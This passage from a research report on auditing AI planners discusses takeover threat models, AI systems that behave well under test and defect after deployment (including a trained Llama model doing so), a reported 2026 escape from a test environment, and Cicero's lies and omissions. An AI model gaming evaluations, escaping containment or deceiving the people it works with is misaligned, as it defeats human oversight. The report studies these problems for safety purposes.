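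If the test offers no way of taking control, $p$ is 0 and compliance earns the most reward, so a system that would seize control given the chance behaves just like one that never would. The system's behaviour is informative only if the test offers a real chance, but then it may take control.

Testers could try to avoid both problems by faking the opportunity, for instance in a simulation where a takeover appears possible but has no effect outside the simulation. Cohen agrees that this works as long as the system is fooled. Once a system recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until its developers deploy it. He warns that the method could work for years on systems that don't recognise the test, and that those results would not show how the first system to recognise it would behave after deployment.

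The dilemma therefore depends on test recognition only when the opportunity is fake. A robot in front of a locked door does not need to know it is being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) adds the case of a system that behaves harmlessly until a fixed date, by which time its developers will have deployed it. Recognising a test need not take much intelligence. Osogami compares the problem to industrial product tests and cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

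Even a slight suspicion can change the outcome of a test. Suppose the system sees a 6% chance that the opportunity is fake, and expects to earn nothing by taking a fake one. Its chance of success drops from 0.95 to 0.893, which is below 0.9, so it complies. The tester doesn't learn what the system would do if it were sure the opportunity was real. But a system that stays equally suspicious after deployment will comply there too, so the danger comes from one that can tell a test from deployment.

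### The proposed rules and their threshold

Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit developing sufficiently capable LTPAs and to place strict controls on the resources needed to build them. A database abstract of the article also mentions mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen said a law might define an LTPA, list the capabilities that would let one escape human control, and estimate the resources and training needed to produce those capabilities. Developers could not build an LTPA above that level. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen does not expect them to pursue radically superhuman plans, however good the imitation. To limit development abroad, a government could restrict access to the necessary resources or make treaties that include verification.

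The rule would err on the side of prohibition. Osogami quotes the article as saying that a system should count as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources to "potentially exhibit" the dangerous capabilities. Nobody would have to demonstrate the capability first, which is consistent with the argument that doing so would be unsafe. Cohen admits that the law would also stop some harmless systems, and wants to relax it when researchers find a way to verify that an advanced LTPA is safe.

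He does not offer a firm threshold, but he suggests the number of arithmetic operations used in training as a crude proxy and mentions figures from "10 to the 20 something" to "10 to the 30 something". For comparison, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities. A threshold is hard to set partly because how capable a system must be to escape control depends on how well people guard against it.

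Training compute is a particularly poor measure for planners. Developers can train a world model once and then have the planner compare 500 plans or 500,000, over 15 steps or 1,500. The training compute is the same in every case, but the horizon and the chance of success may differ greatly. Osogami makes the same objection about language-model agents that search at run time. He argues that counting run-time computation would not solve this, because several copies can work in parallel, one run can reuse the stored results of another, and a system that keeps learning has no clear division between training and use.

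### What a passed test leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the testing problem a mathematical form. He considers hypotheses about a system, each of which specifies how it would behave in every possible situation. Two hypotheses are normatively indistinguishable if they give the same probability to everything an evaluator can observe. His Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

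1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with being under evaluation.
3. Two hypotheses exist that agree on all the tested histories and disagree elsewhere.

No behavioural test within that evaluation can then distinguish between the two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of the observed record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and those of the system's responses. Both factors are the same under either hypothesis, so the record is equally likely under both.

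The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof does not require the system to react to the signal. The café robot satisfies the theorem without recognising any test, as long as nobody has tested it near an awning with no addressee. The theorems on prediction from behaviour in the previous section also allow several internal models to fit one record. Adding the signal shows that an auditor can test exactly the right hazard and still be misled by an unrelated cue.

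Santos-Grueiro simulates this with agents that have to cross a bridge over lava. In the evaluation, the bridge always has guardrails, and in deployment it has them only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a risky shortcut when few guardrails are visible. Over 100,000 episodes per agent and condition, the failure rates were:

| Agent | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
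| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the two conditions:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the total variation distance between the system's actions in evaluation and in deployment. $R$ is the condition (evaluation or deployment, each equally likely), and $Z$ is what the system observes. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the observations reveal about the condition. The formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose the only clue lets a delivery robot guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is in a test. The mutual information is then about 0.005, and $V$ is at most 0.10. If the robot chose the cycle path on 1% of test trips, it could choose it on at most about 11% of real ones.

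This gives auditors a reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as possible. But the bound is hard to apply to a very capable system, because $Z$ includes everything the system can observe. An auditor can train a classifier to distinguish test recordings from real ones, but this shows only that the clues are at least as informative as those the classifier uses, since the system may find better ones.

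To show that a real model can behave this way, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model gave the intended answer to every new prompt that used the original wording, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases when the announcement was paraphrased. In the paraphrased cases, it refused about as often under "deployment" as under "evaluation". It had learned to react to particular wording, and there is little sign that it recognised evaluations in general. Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of training as evidence that a preference for simple solutions won't rule out such behaviour. But he trained for it directly, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it. He also states that good behaviour in a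 test does not imply deception and that tests remain useful.

### Whether white-box access escapes the dilemma

Two systems that act alike in every test may compute their actions differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore regards access to internal activations as a natural way to distinguish them, though he does not claim that current tools are good enough.

If a planner has separate components, an auditor could disconnect the delivery robot's motors, set its latent state to one that represents an unattended reward terminal, and see which plan scores best. The robot would have no real opportunity to exploit, and because the auditor would bypass the encoder, it would have no camera image that might show signs of a test.

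This would avoid the dilemma as Cohen and colleagues state it, but the auditor would have to know which latent state represents an unattended terminal and be able to read the resulting plan. An artificial state might also never arise in use, in which case the auditor would learn little from the plan. If the method could be made reliable for very capable planners, it would be a reason to relax the prohibition, as Cohen intends, but the mere possibility of such a method does not make those planners testable yet.

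### Agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the European AI Office.

The incident supports the premise that a test can create the danger it is meant to measure, because the models reached a real company's systems during an evaluation in a test environment. It does not support the premise that dangerous systems behave well under test, since these models misbehaved during one.

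They were also language-model agents, without a separate world model and planner, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the systems this report covers. Yann LeCun draws his own conclusions from it, and a later section covers his proposal.

### Testing in stages

Regulators could let a system start with few powers and extend them after each successful test. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes mandatory pre-release tests tied to standardised levels of agency, and compares these tests to crash tests for cars. The system would have to remain controllable and within its designated level under adversarial conditions. Policymakers could also set different limits for different industries.

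OpenAI's experience shows both the value and the limits of this approach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. It concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so developers also need to monitor a system and be able to pause it or return it to an earlier state.

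Stages work well for failures that appear while the system is still weak, but badly for the system in the calculation above. If its chance of success starts at 0.5 and rises by five percentage points at each stage, the system complies at every stage up to 0.9 and tries to take control at 0.95. The first test to reveal its goal is therefore also the first dangerous one. A less accurate planner might overestimate its chances and try too early, which would warn the developers, but a safety case cannot rely on that mistake.

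Using weaker AI systems as supervisors does not reassure Cohen if they are also reinforcement learners. A system that gained control of the reward could give its supervisors the maximum reward for doing nothing. He does not raise this objection to supervisors that imitate people.

### Limiting the number of autonomous actions

Osogami would regulate how many actions a system may take before a person has to step in. Designers would first exclude actions that are dangerous on their own. If experience then shows that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, the system may take $T$ actions in a row. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

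Any limit on the number of actions has to count only those that matter. A delivery robot that sends ten motor commands per second sends 6,000 on a ten-minute trip, so a regulator might count road crossings instead. When several agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He also leaves open how to ensure that a system stops at its limit.

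The rule's advantage over a compute threshold is that it applies however developers built the system, and nobody has to observe the full state of the world. But the step from $T-1$ to $T$ actions assumes that risk grows gradually. A system that behaves well for 1,000 actions and attempts a takeover on the 1,001st would pass every earlier test. The limit would still restrict the damage if one more action can't do much harm. However, it restricts only the actions between two human checks, so a planner with a memory could spread a longer plan over many approved sequences.

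### Building planners with short horizons

Cohen's alternative, Boxed Myopic AI, shortens the period over which the system maximises reward to a single episode, during which it works with a person in a sealed room. To leave, the person presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The system may predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects cannot change the reward it is maximising.

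In the calculation, the system cannot gain by trying to take control if the episode is shorter than the $k$ steps required. This remains true if the system becomes more capable, unless it also learns to take control in fewer steps. The sealed room is meant to keep any route to outside control longer than the episode.

A short horizon is also easier to audit than a goal. If a planner adds up predicted rewards to the end of the episode, an auditor with the source code can check where the sum stops and whether it includes any learned estimate of later reward. The drawback, as Cohen acknowledges, is that the system cannot interact quickly with the outside world. A delivery robot cannot do its job from a sealed room, though a system that advises on next week's delivery routes could.

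## Reading a plan from inside a Sokoban-playing network

An auditor who could read a planner's next moves from its activations would know them before the system acted. The most detailed attempts to do this concern a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its developers trained it without a world model or a built-in planning procedure. If it plans, the plan is somewhere in its activations and the auditor has to locate it, whereas PlaNet's program stores a list of the action sequences it compares.

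### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The version discussed here has three layers, and each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network learned from reward alone, yet DRC agents do better at Sokoban than MuZero, and they solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. Both facts suggest planning, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb could have the same effect.

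### Probing for planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network plans square by square, and defined two concepts that apply to each square of the board:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

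Only the finished episode shows the right answers. Bush and colleagues therefore ran the network for 3,000 episodes, recorded its activations, labelled each square by what happened there later, and trained a linear probe on the result. The probe computes a score for each of the five possible answers $k$ (up, down, left, right and never):

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ stands for the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, and $w_k$ is a vector of 32 learned weights. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it is far too simple to solve the puzzle itself.

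They tested the probes on 1,000 new episodes. For comparison, they trained probes that received the contents of the square instead of the activations. The table shows F1 scores for the middle layer. F1 combines the share of a probe's answers that are correct (precision) with the share of real cases it finds (recall), and 1 is a perfect score.

| Concept and input | Never | Up | Down | Left | Right |
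|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box push, from activations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Box push, from the board | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Agent approach, from activations | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Agent approach, from the board | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The scores for "never" mean little, because a probe that always answered "never" would be right about box pushes on roughly nine squares in ten. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the board probes, since empty squares look alike. When Bush and colleagues let both kinds of probe also see the eight surrounding squares, the board probes scored between 0.40 and 0.42 for the four box directions, while the probes on activations still scored at least 0.93.

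Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stores a timetable, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". These probes took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than probes given the board. The network apparently stores where it will push the boxes but not when. An auditor can therefore read the routes but often cannot tell which one the agent will follow first.

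### How the plan develops

The network's memory changes with every tick, so the probes can follow the plan as it develops. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probe scores rose over these ticks, meaning the plan came closer to what the agent later did.

When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, for several boxes at once. In one level, the arrows first take a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would block the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next ticks, the arrows change to a longer route that keeps the corridor open. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the network evaluating a plan and rejecting it, but their evidence is selected examples from levels they designed to make plans easy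 to see.

### Testing whether the network uses the plan

A high probe score shows that the activations correlate with the later moves, but not that the network uses this information. A probe might detect rain from the delivery robot's activations because wet streets look different on camera, even if rain doesn't affect the robot's route. To find out whether the network uses the information, someone has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

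Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's own weights to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

Adding the vector for "never" at a square should make the network plan to avoid that square. Researchers tested this on levels that the agent could solve by a short or a long route, and where it normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

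| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Even the random vectors sometimes diverted the agent, and their success rates varied widely. For box routes, the probe vectors had a modest advantage over them in layer 1 and a large one in layer 3. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide less evidence than 200 independent levels would. In another experiment, Bush and colleagues used levels that the agent fails without extra computation time. Adding the right plan to its activations often enabled it to solve them without that time.

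Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had tested similar probes on a DRC network of their own, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they changed the activations $h$ by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)$$

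where $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes. They then measured how often the agent's action followed the intervention:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action follows, average | Action follows, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
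| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if any of the alternative directions works, because the network often resists a push that would leave a box stuck. The probe for the next box predicts well, but editing the activations it reads hardly changes what the agent does. An auditor who relied on the probe's F1 score would wrongly conclude that it shows the network's decision.

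The low figures for the agent's own moves seem to contradict Bush and colleagues' success rates of over 90%. A likely explanation is that the agent's path matters only while it is not pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues built for this test, all the boxes were in one region and the agent had to walk there first, so it had to choose a path.

### Whether the network searches

A network can have a plan without searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the computation time the network needed did not correlate with the number of positions that a standard search algorithm explored.

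They did find that the agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle before an irreversible push. During these circles, its plan changes 60% faster than at other times.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A year later, the same research group worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, each holding one number for every square, and found 59 path channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. If the "box moves right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box to the right from there. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly from these channels, without training a probe.

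To test this classification, they erased what the path channels had stored from one step to the next. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% with probes. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own moves redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% with probes. According to the 2025 paper, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe is trained to predict the plan, and a channel that follows the plan without influencing it can improve that prediction.

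The network's weights show how it builds a plan:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate the path channels next to them.
2. Other filters extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefer to continue straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can emerge.
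4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The extension filters encode where each move leads, so the network has learned part of a world model without being given one. The suppression in step 4 also reopens the question of whether the network searches. In 2024, the researchers found no evidence that the network represents several plans at once. In 2025, they showed a level with two equally good routes, where both were active at first and then one suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Whether this is search depends on whether suppression counts as comparing values, since a route can also win by being the first to connect a box to a target.

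The main mechanisms reappeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. But 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. The researchers labeled the channels by inspecting every one by hand, which was possible because the network is small, with 1.29 million parameters.

### What an auditor could verify

Suppose the mandate forbids pushing a box off a certain square. Before each move, the auditor can read the box plan and stop the agent if the plan includes such a push. In tests by Bush and colleagues, the middle-layer probe found 91% to 93% of later pushes with the correct direction. A single reading would therefore miss up to 9% of breaches, though the auditor can repeat it before every move. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

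A behavioural test cannot give this warning, because it detects a breach only after the agent has committed it. But the warning applies only to the current plan, which the network can revise. When the researchers stopped forcing the network to follow a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed that.

The auditor needs white-box access and, for the probes, recordings of what the network did after each reading. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every stage of training they examined, so an auditor should expect to do the same after each update. Someone also has to guess which concept to probe for. If the mandate depended on the order in which the agent moves the boxes, probes for the two concepts Bush and colleagues used would not show a planned breach.

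Nothing in training rewarded this network for hiding its plan. If developers penalized the network during training whenever the probe raised a warning, it might learn to store the plan in a form the probe misses. The probe's good scores would not carry over to such a network.

### Why a plan does not reveal the goal

A decoded Sokoban plan in which a box moves to a target does not by itself show that the network's goal is to put boxes on targets. The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else.

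When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. A modified agent reached 65.42%.

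More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that found them anywhere. But someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters, as with the café robot's green awnings.

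Reading a plan reveals an agent's next moves early, but it cannot distinguish between goals that lead to the same moves. On every CoinRun training level, the coin, the end wall and the right-hand edge are in the same place, so an agent seeking any of the three would plan the same series of jumps. Even an auditor who could read that plan perfectly could not tell which one the agent was seeking. The same difficulty arose in the theorems on prediction from behaviour, where allowing for a proxy goal widened the bounds on what an agent might do.

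Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimates. Their training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised the estimate considerably.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An auditor who took the critic's estimates for the agent's goal would have discovered that the coin did not matter, but wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall. A planner that ranks plans by estimated value uses those estimates directly to choose, so reading them should be more informative.

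Reverse engineering the Sokoban network revealed one difference between the training objective and the network's learned goal. In training, every step reduces the reward by 0.1, so the objective favours short solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not encode a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects a box to a target sooner. They used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They consider the difference harmless, but finding it required analysing the weights, because on ordinary levels the plans match what one would expect from the objective. The next section discusses how auditors have also searched for hidden objectives in language models without being told what to look for.

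### Whether an explicit world model is easier to read

A separate world model should make the auditor's work easier. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a paper on a vehicle that explores unknown surroundings, gives several reasons: people can see what the agent expects, intervene if that looks unrealistic, and find out whether a failure came from the world model or the policy. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the decoders in the third version of Dreamer, which predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. They also turn latent states back into images, so an auditor can watch a rollout as a video.

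How much information a model's predicted states contain depends on how the model was trained. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a latent state trained to reproduce images may preserve irrelevant detail, whereas one trained to predict reward better preserves what matters for planning. MuZero's latent state is trained to predict reward, so an auditor can read only numbers such as expected rewards from it.

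He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether those numbers are right. They trained 30 agents each on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $u_k$ predicted by the model with the rewards $r_k$ that the real environment gave:

$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_k\Big|$$

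where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For sequences that the agent itself would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with their length. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error.

This weakness normally doesn't show in MuZero because its search uses a learned policy to suggest promising actions, which are also the ones the model predicts best. When He and colleagues removed these suggestions, planning failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. A search that used the environment's correct rules instead of the learned model did much better in both tasks.

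How useful the model's estimates are to an auditor depends on the question. If the delivery robot worked like MuZero, the model's low estimate for the route around the library would help explain why the robot rejected that route, even if the estimate was wrong. The same estimate would be poor evidence of whether the route was safe, because the robot rarely goes there. He et al. caution that their results may not apply to systems trained with additional objectives.

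Three more recent systems had similar trouble. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a world model that learns without reward, on three simple tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They call a world model faithful if its latent state keeps all information about the real state and if its predictions satisfy

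$$\hat{f}(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

Here $f$ is the real environment, $r$ turns a real state $s$ into a latent state, and $\hat{f}$ is the world model's prediction. Predicting the result of action $a$ in the latent space must give the same latent state as taking the action in the real environment and encoding the resulting state. Latent rollout consistency measures how closely this holds by comparing predicted latent states with those encoded from real observations.

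DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite very low consistency. With camera images as input, the decoded rollouts for the cart and pole departed visibly from reality within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Probes on the current latent state were much more accurate. Their position errors were mostly below 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled data, and their velocity errors were between 3% and 22% of the control's. Reading the present state correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the future correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by adding noise to a perfect simulator's predictions, which lowered the reward but left the probes' scores perfect.

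The failures are more striking because the three tasks are very simple. However, the test used random actions to cover many states, and MuZero's errors were also largest for actions the agent would rarely choose. The models may do better on their own plans.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for inaccurate rollouts. If so, an auditor who watches DreamerV3's rollouts may clearly see a predicted future that will not happen and that did not determine the action. The Sokoban plans were harder to find, but the interventions showed that the network acts on them. An auditor could apply the same test to an explicit world model by changing a predicted state and checking whether the system then chooses a different action.

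## Comparing Cicero's messages with its plans

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, stores its planned move as a list of orders that anyone who knows the game can read. It also writes messages to the other players about what it will do. An auditor can therefore check whether Cicero is open about its plans by comparing each message with the plan, without training probes as researchers did for the Sokoban network.

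### How Cicero chooses a move

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then everyone submits orders at the same time. If two equally supported units try to enter the same region, neither gets in. Players therefore make little progress without allies, but no agreement is binding.

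Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero works. A network trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely each player is to choose each set of orders. A planner then adjusts these estimates, because people also try to do well. It assumes that player $i$ maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

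Here $\pi_i$ gives the probability that the player chooses each set of orders, $\pi_{-i}$ does the same for the other players, and $u_i$ is the player's expected score. The last term measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from the network's estimate $\tau_i$. As $\lambda$ increases, the planner's predictions shift from the play that maximizes expected score toward the way people played in the training games.

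The planner evaluates a combination of orders by computing the next position from the rules and using a value network to estimate the final scores from that position. Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against the moves it predicts for the other six players.

Cicero only partly fits the definition of a model-based planning system. To predict the next position, it has to learn only what the other players will order, because the game's rules determine the result of any set of orders. The planner looks one turn ahead and relies on the value network to evaluate what comes after. Cicero also has no separate cost function. The limit to audit is Meta's claim that Cicero's messages are honest.

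In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta had not told them that they were playing against a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### How the plan controls the messages

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes Cicero's messages. Its input includes the conversation, the board and an intent, which lists planned orders for Cicero and the recipient. Cicero's orders in the intent are the ones it currently plans to submit. The recipient's orders are the ones that would help Cicero most among those the recipient might plausibly choose.

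To learn how messages relate to plans, the language model needed human messages labelled with intents. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another network to predict orders from conversations, and used it to label each message with the orders its sender seemed to be announcing. The orders people finally submitted would have been poor labels, because people lie and change their minds. The 5% of turns most likely to contain lies were removed from the labelling network's training data.

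The language model still learned from messages in which people lied, though later critics and commentators describe this step as if it had removed lies from all of Cicero's training data. But the label for a lie was normally the move it announced, so the language model learned to announce whatever orders it received.

Bakhtin and colleagues also changed the intent while keeping the position the same, much as researchers edited the Sokoban network's plan. Given three different intents for England, the language model wrote clearly different messages to France, Germany and Russia. Two experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 positions. About 93% were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents. The experts were on the team and had selected the positions themselves, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary games.

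### What the filters remove

Every message has to pass several filters before Cicero sends it. One filter, a set of 16 classifiers, checks for nonsense, such as a reference to a move that never happened. It rejected 53% of the messages in the tournament games, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022).

Another filter looks for contradictions between a message and the plan. A network estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders $a$ from the conversation $D$, first without the new message $m$ and then with it. The filter rejects the message if

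$$P(a \mid D, m) - P(a \mid D) < -0.005$$

Suppose Cicero plans to move a fleet into the English Channel, and the conversation so far suggests a 40% probability that it will. A message saying that the fleet will go elsewhere might lower that to 10%, so the filter would reject it. A message about Germany might leave the probability at 40%, so it would pass.

In a test on 1,013 messages, this filter caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan, or 65%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The result may also be too favourable, because Bakhtin and colleagues set the threshold on the same messages.

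Honest messages can help an opponent defend against an attack, so Cicero has another filter for sensitive situations. It predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages, calculates how well Cicero's planned orders would then do, and discards the three messages with the worst results. A message that reveals the attack on the Channel would probably be among them, because England would defend itself.

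The filters work against both false announcements and damaging disclosures, but messages that don't mention the attack can pass through them. We should therefore expect Cicero to omit things more often than it lies, and an audit that looks only for false statements would miss these omissions.

### Separating a lie from a changed plan

Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits the latest one at the end of the turn. If the log keeps every version, an auditor can compare a message with both the plan at the time and the final move.

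Suppose Cicero plays France and has a fleet in Brest. England asks where the fleet is going. The table shows four ways in which the turn might continue:

| Case | Plan when Cicero replies | Reply to England | Order submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept promise | Mid-Atlantic | "To the Mid-Atlantic." | Mid-Atlantic |
| Lie | English Channel | "To the Mid-Atlantic." | English Channel |
| Changed plan | Mid-Atlantic | "To the Mid-Atlantic." | English Channel |
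| Omission | English Channel | "Germany worries me more." | English Channel |

England sees the same reply and the same attack whether Cicero lied or changed its plan after replying. An auditor can tell which happened only from Cicero's plan at the time of the reply. Without that plan, the auditor would also miss a lie that later came true, for instance if Cicero planned to enter the Channel, said it would move to the Mid-Atlantic, and then did move to the Mid-Atlantic.

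A changed plan needs further investigation. For example, Germany might have proposed an attack on England a minute after the reply, and Cicero might have accepted. If Cicero then repeated its promise to England, that second message was a lie. Staying silent would have left England with a false belief that Cicero could have corrected. Whether that silence is a breach depends on whether the mandate requires Cicero to correct earlier statements.

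Cicero gives some weight to its earlier messages when it chooses its orders. It picks the set $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + 0.003\,\ln \tau_i(a_i)$$

where $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the probability of those orders given the conversation. If the promised move is 100 times as probable as the attack, the attack has to raise Cicero's expected score by more than $0.003 \ln 100 \approx 0.014$. The average score is one seventh, or about 0.143, so a gain of a tenth of that is enough to break the promise. The calculation doesn't include the lasting loss of England's trust, because Cicero does not model how its messages affect later relationships.

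The log also has gaps. The planner calculates orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitates people predicts the later ones. If Cicero promises support for next year, the log contains a forecast of what a person might do, not a calculated plan. An intent also cannot represent a conditional promise such as "I will help if Germany attacks you".

In the fast league games, Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update its orders. A message to England could therefore be based on an intent that was out of date. An auditor would need to know which intent each machine used, and when.

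### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They concede Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Meta's project page links Cicero's strength as a player to its use of honesty.

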